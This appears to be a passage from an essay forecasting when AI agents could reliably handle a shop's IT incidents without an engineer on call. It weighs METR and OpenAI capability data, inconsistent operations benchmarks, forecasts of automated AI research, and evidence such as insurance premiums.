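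Unclear goals are another obstacle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially where a program could check the answer, but did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

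Only some of an owner's work can be checked quickly. A program can measure within minutes whether a rollback worked, but nobody can tell that soon whether delaying the vouchers for a week was wise. Two sensible managers might still disagree about it a year later. So agents will probably learn to repair the checkout well before they learn to decide what it needs.

Liability could delay a handover even after agents are good enough, because an owner who would bear most of the loss from a failure may still keep an engineer on call.

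### What forecasters expect

Resolve AI sells agents for operations work, and its chief executive predicted that such agents would resolve perhaps most incidents automatically by the end of 2026. Even if he was right, people would still have to handle the remaining incidents.

Other forecasts are about AI research. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives somewhat less than an even chance that an AI that can fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

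An AI that capable could presumably run a checkout, so anyone who agrees with Zvi should expect the technical gap to close within a few years. Gathering the evidence would take longer, because the shop would need years of real outages to confirm a 98.4% success rate, unless it could rely on simulated outages.

### Why the test scores don't form a trend

Operations tests would be a better basis for a forecast, but their scores aren't comparable. The best repair rate was 78.5% in the tests by Clark and colleagues, the best result in Incident-Arena was 64.3%, and the best in SRE-Marathon was 41.3 out of 100. SRE-Marathon used cheaper models, and its score also counts sorting alerts and finding causes, so putting the three results on one chart would show a misleading decline.

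Tests differ even in what they count as a repair. Among the 13 that Fu and colleagues compare, only Incident-Arena and InfraBench check a repair again after a wait or a restart. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert clears. Restarting the shop's checkout might satisfy either test, even though the fix wouldn't last.

A like-for-like comparison of models over time needs the same tasks, tools, time limits and grading for every new model. METR comes close for coding, but it also changes its tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledges that this slightly changes what it estimates.

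OpenAI has published a series based on its researchers' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the shorter tasks, the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, the success rate would pass 98.4% in early 2029. But this projection relies on only two data points, which may not be fully comparable because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. The results also come from OpenAI's own estimates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

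The type of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Monitoring a system seems much closer to being automated than changing one, which fits the permissions most companies give their agents today.

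Naam uses these data to argue that coding tests greatly overstate progress. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also finds that the length of real work tasks agents could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's tests would predict.

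### What would change a forecast

Running SRE-Marathon with the strongest models would be the quickest way to get new evidence. Tian and colleagues spent less than $8 a run, so a model that cost 50 times as much would cost about $400 a run. On average, about six faults were active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. If a model repaired most of them in the few minutes before the software reversed them, forecasters should expect unattended operation much sooner, because the fault schedule is deliberately harsher than ordinary production. A poor result would be harder to interpret unless a human team had faced the same faults.

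A large operator could also publish a year of results for a service with nobody on call. A 99.9% target would allow 8.8 hours of downtime a year. The operator should name the service in advance, since otherwise it could try 20 services and publish only the best result. It would also have to report every time an engineer stepped in and the number of incidents, because a year with no incidents would show very little about the agent's ability to make repairs.

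Insurance prices could provide evidence about disasters too rare for one shop to measure. Suppose an insurer would pay the shop $7.2 million if the agent destroyed a day's orders. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a premium of $72,000 a year implies a 1% annual chance of that loss. One cheap policy wouldn't prove much, because the insurer might be underpricing the risk to win customers or know little more about it than the shop does. The owner would learn more by asking several insurers to quote for the shop with and without an engineer on call. If removing the engineer added only $5,000 to the premium, the insurers would be betting their own money that she rarely prevents such a loss. If they refused to cover the shop without her, the owner should keep her on call.
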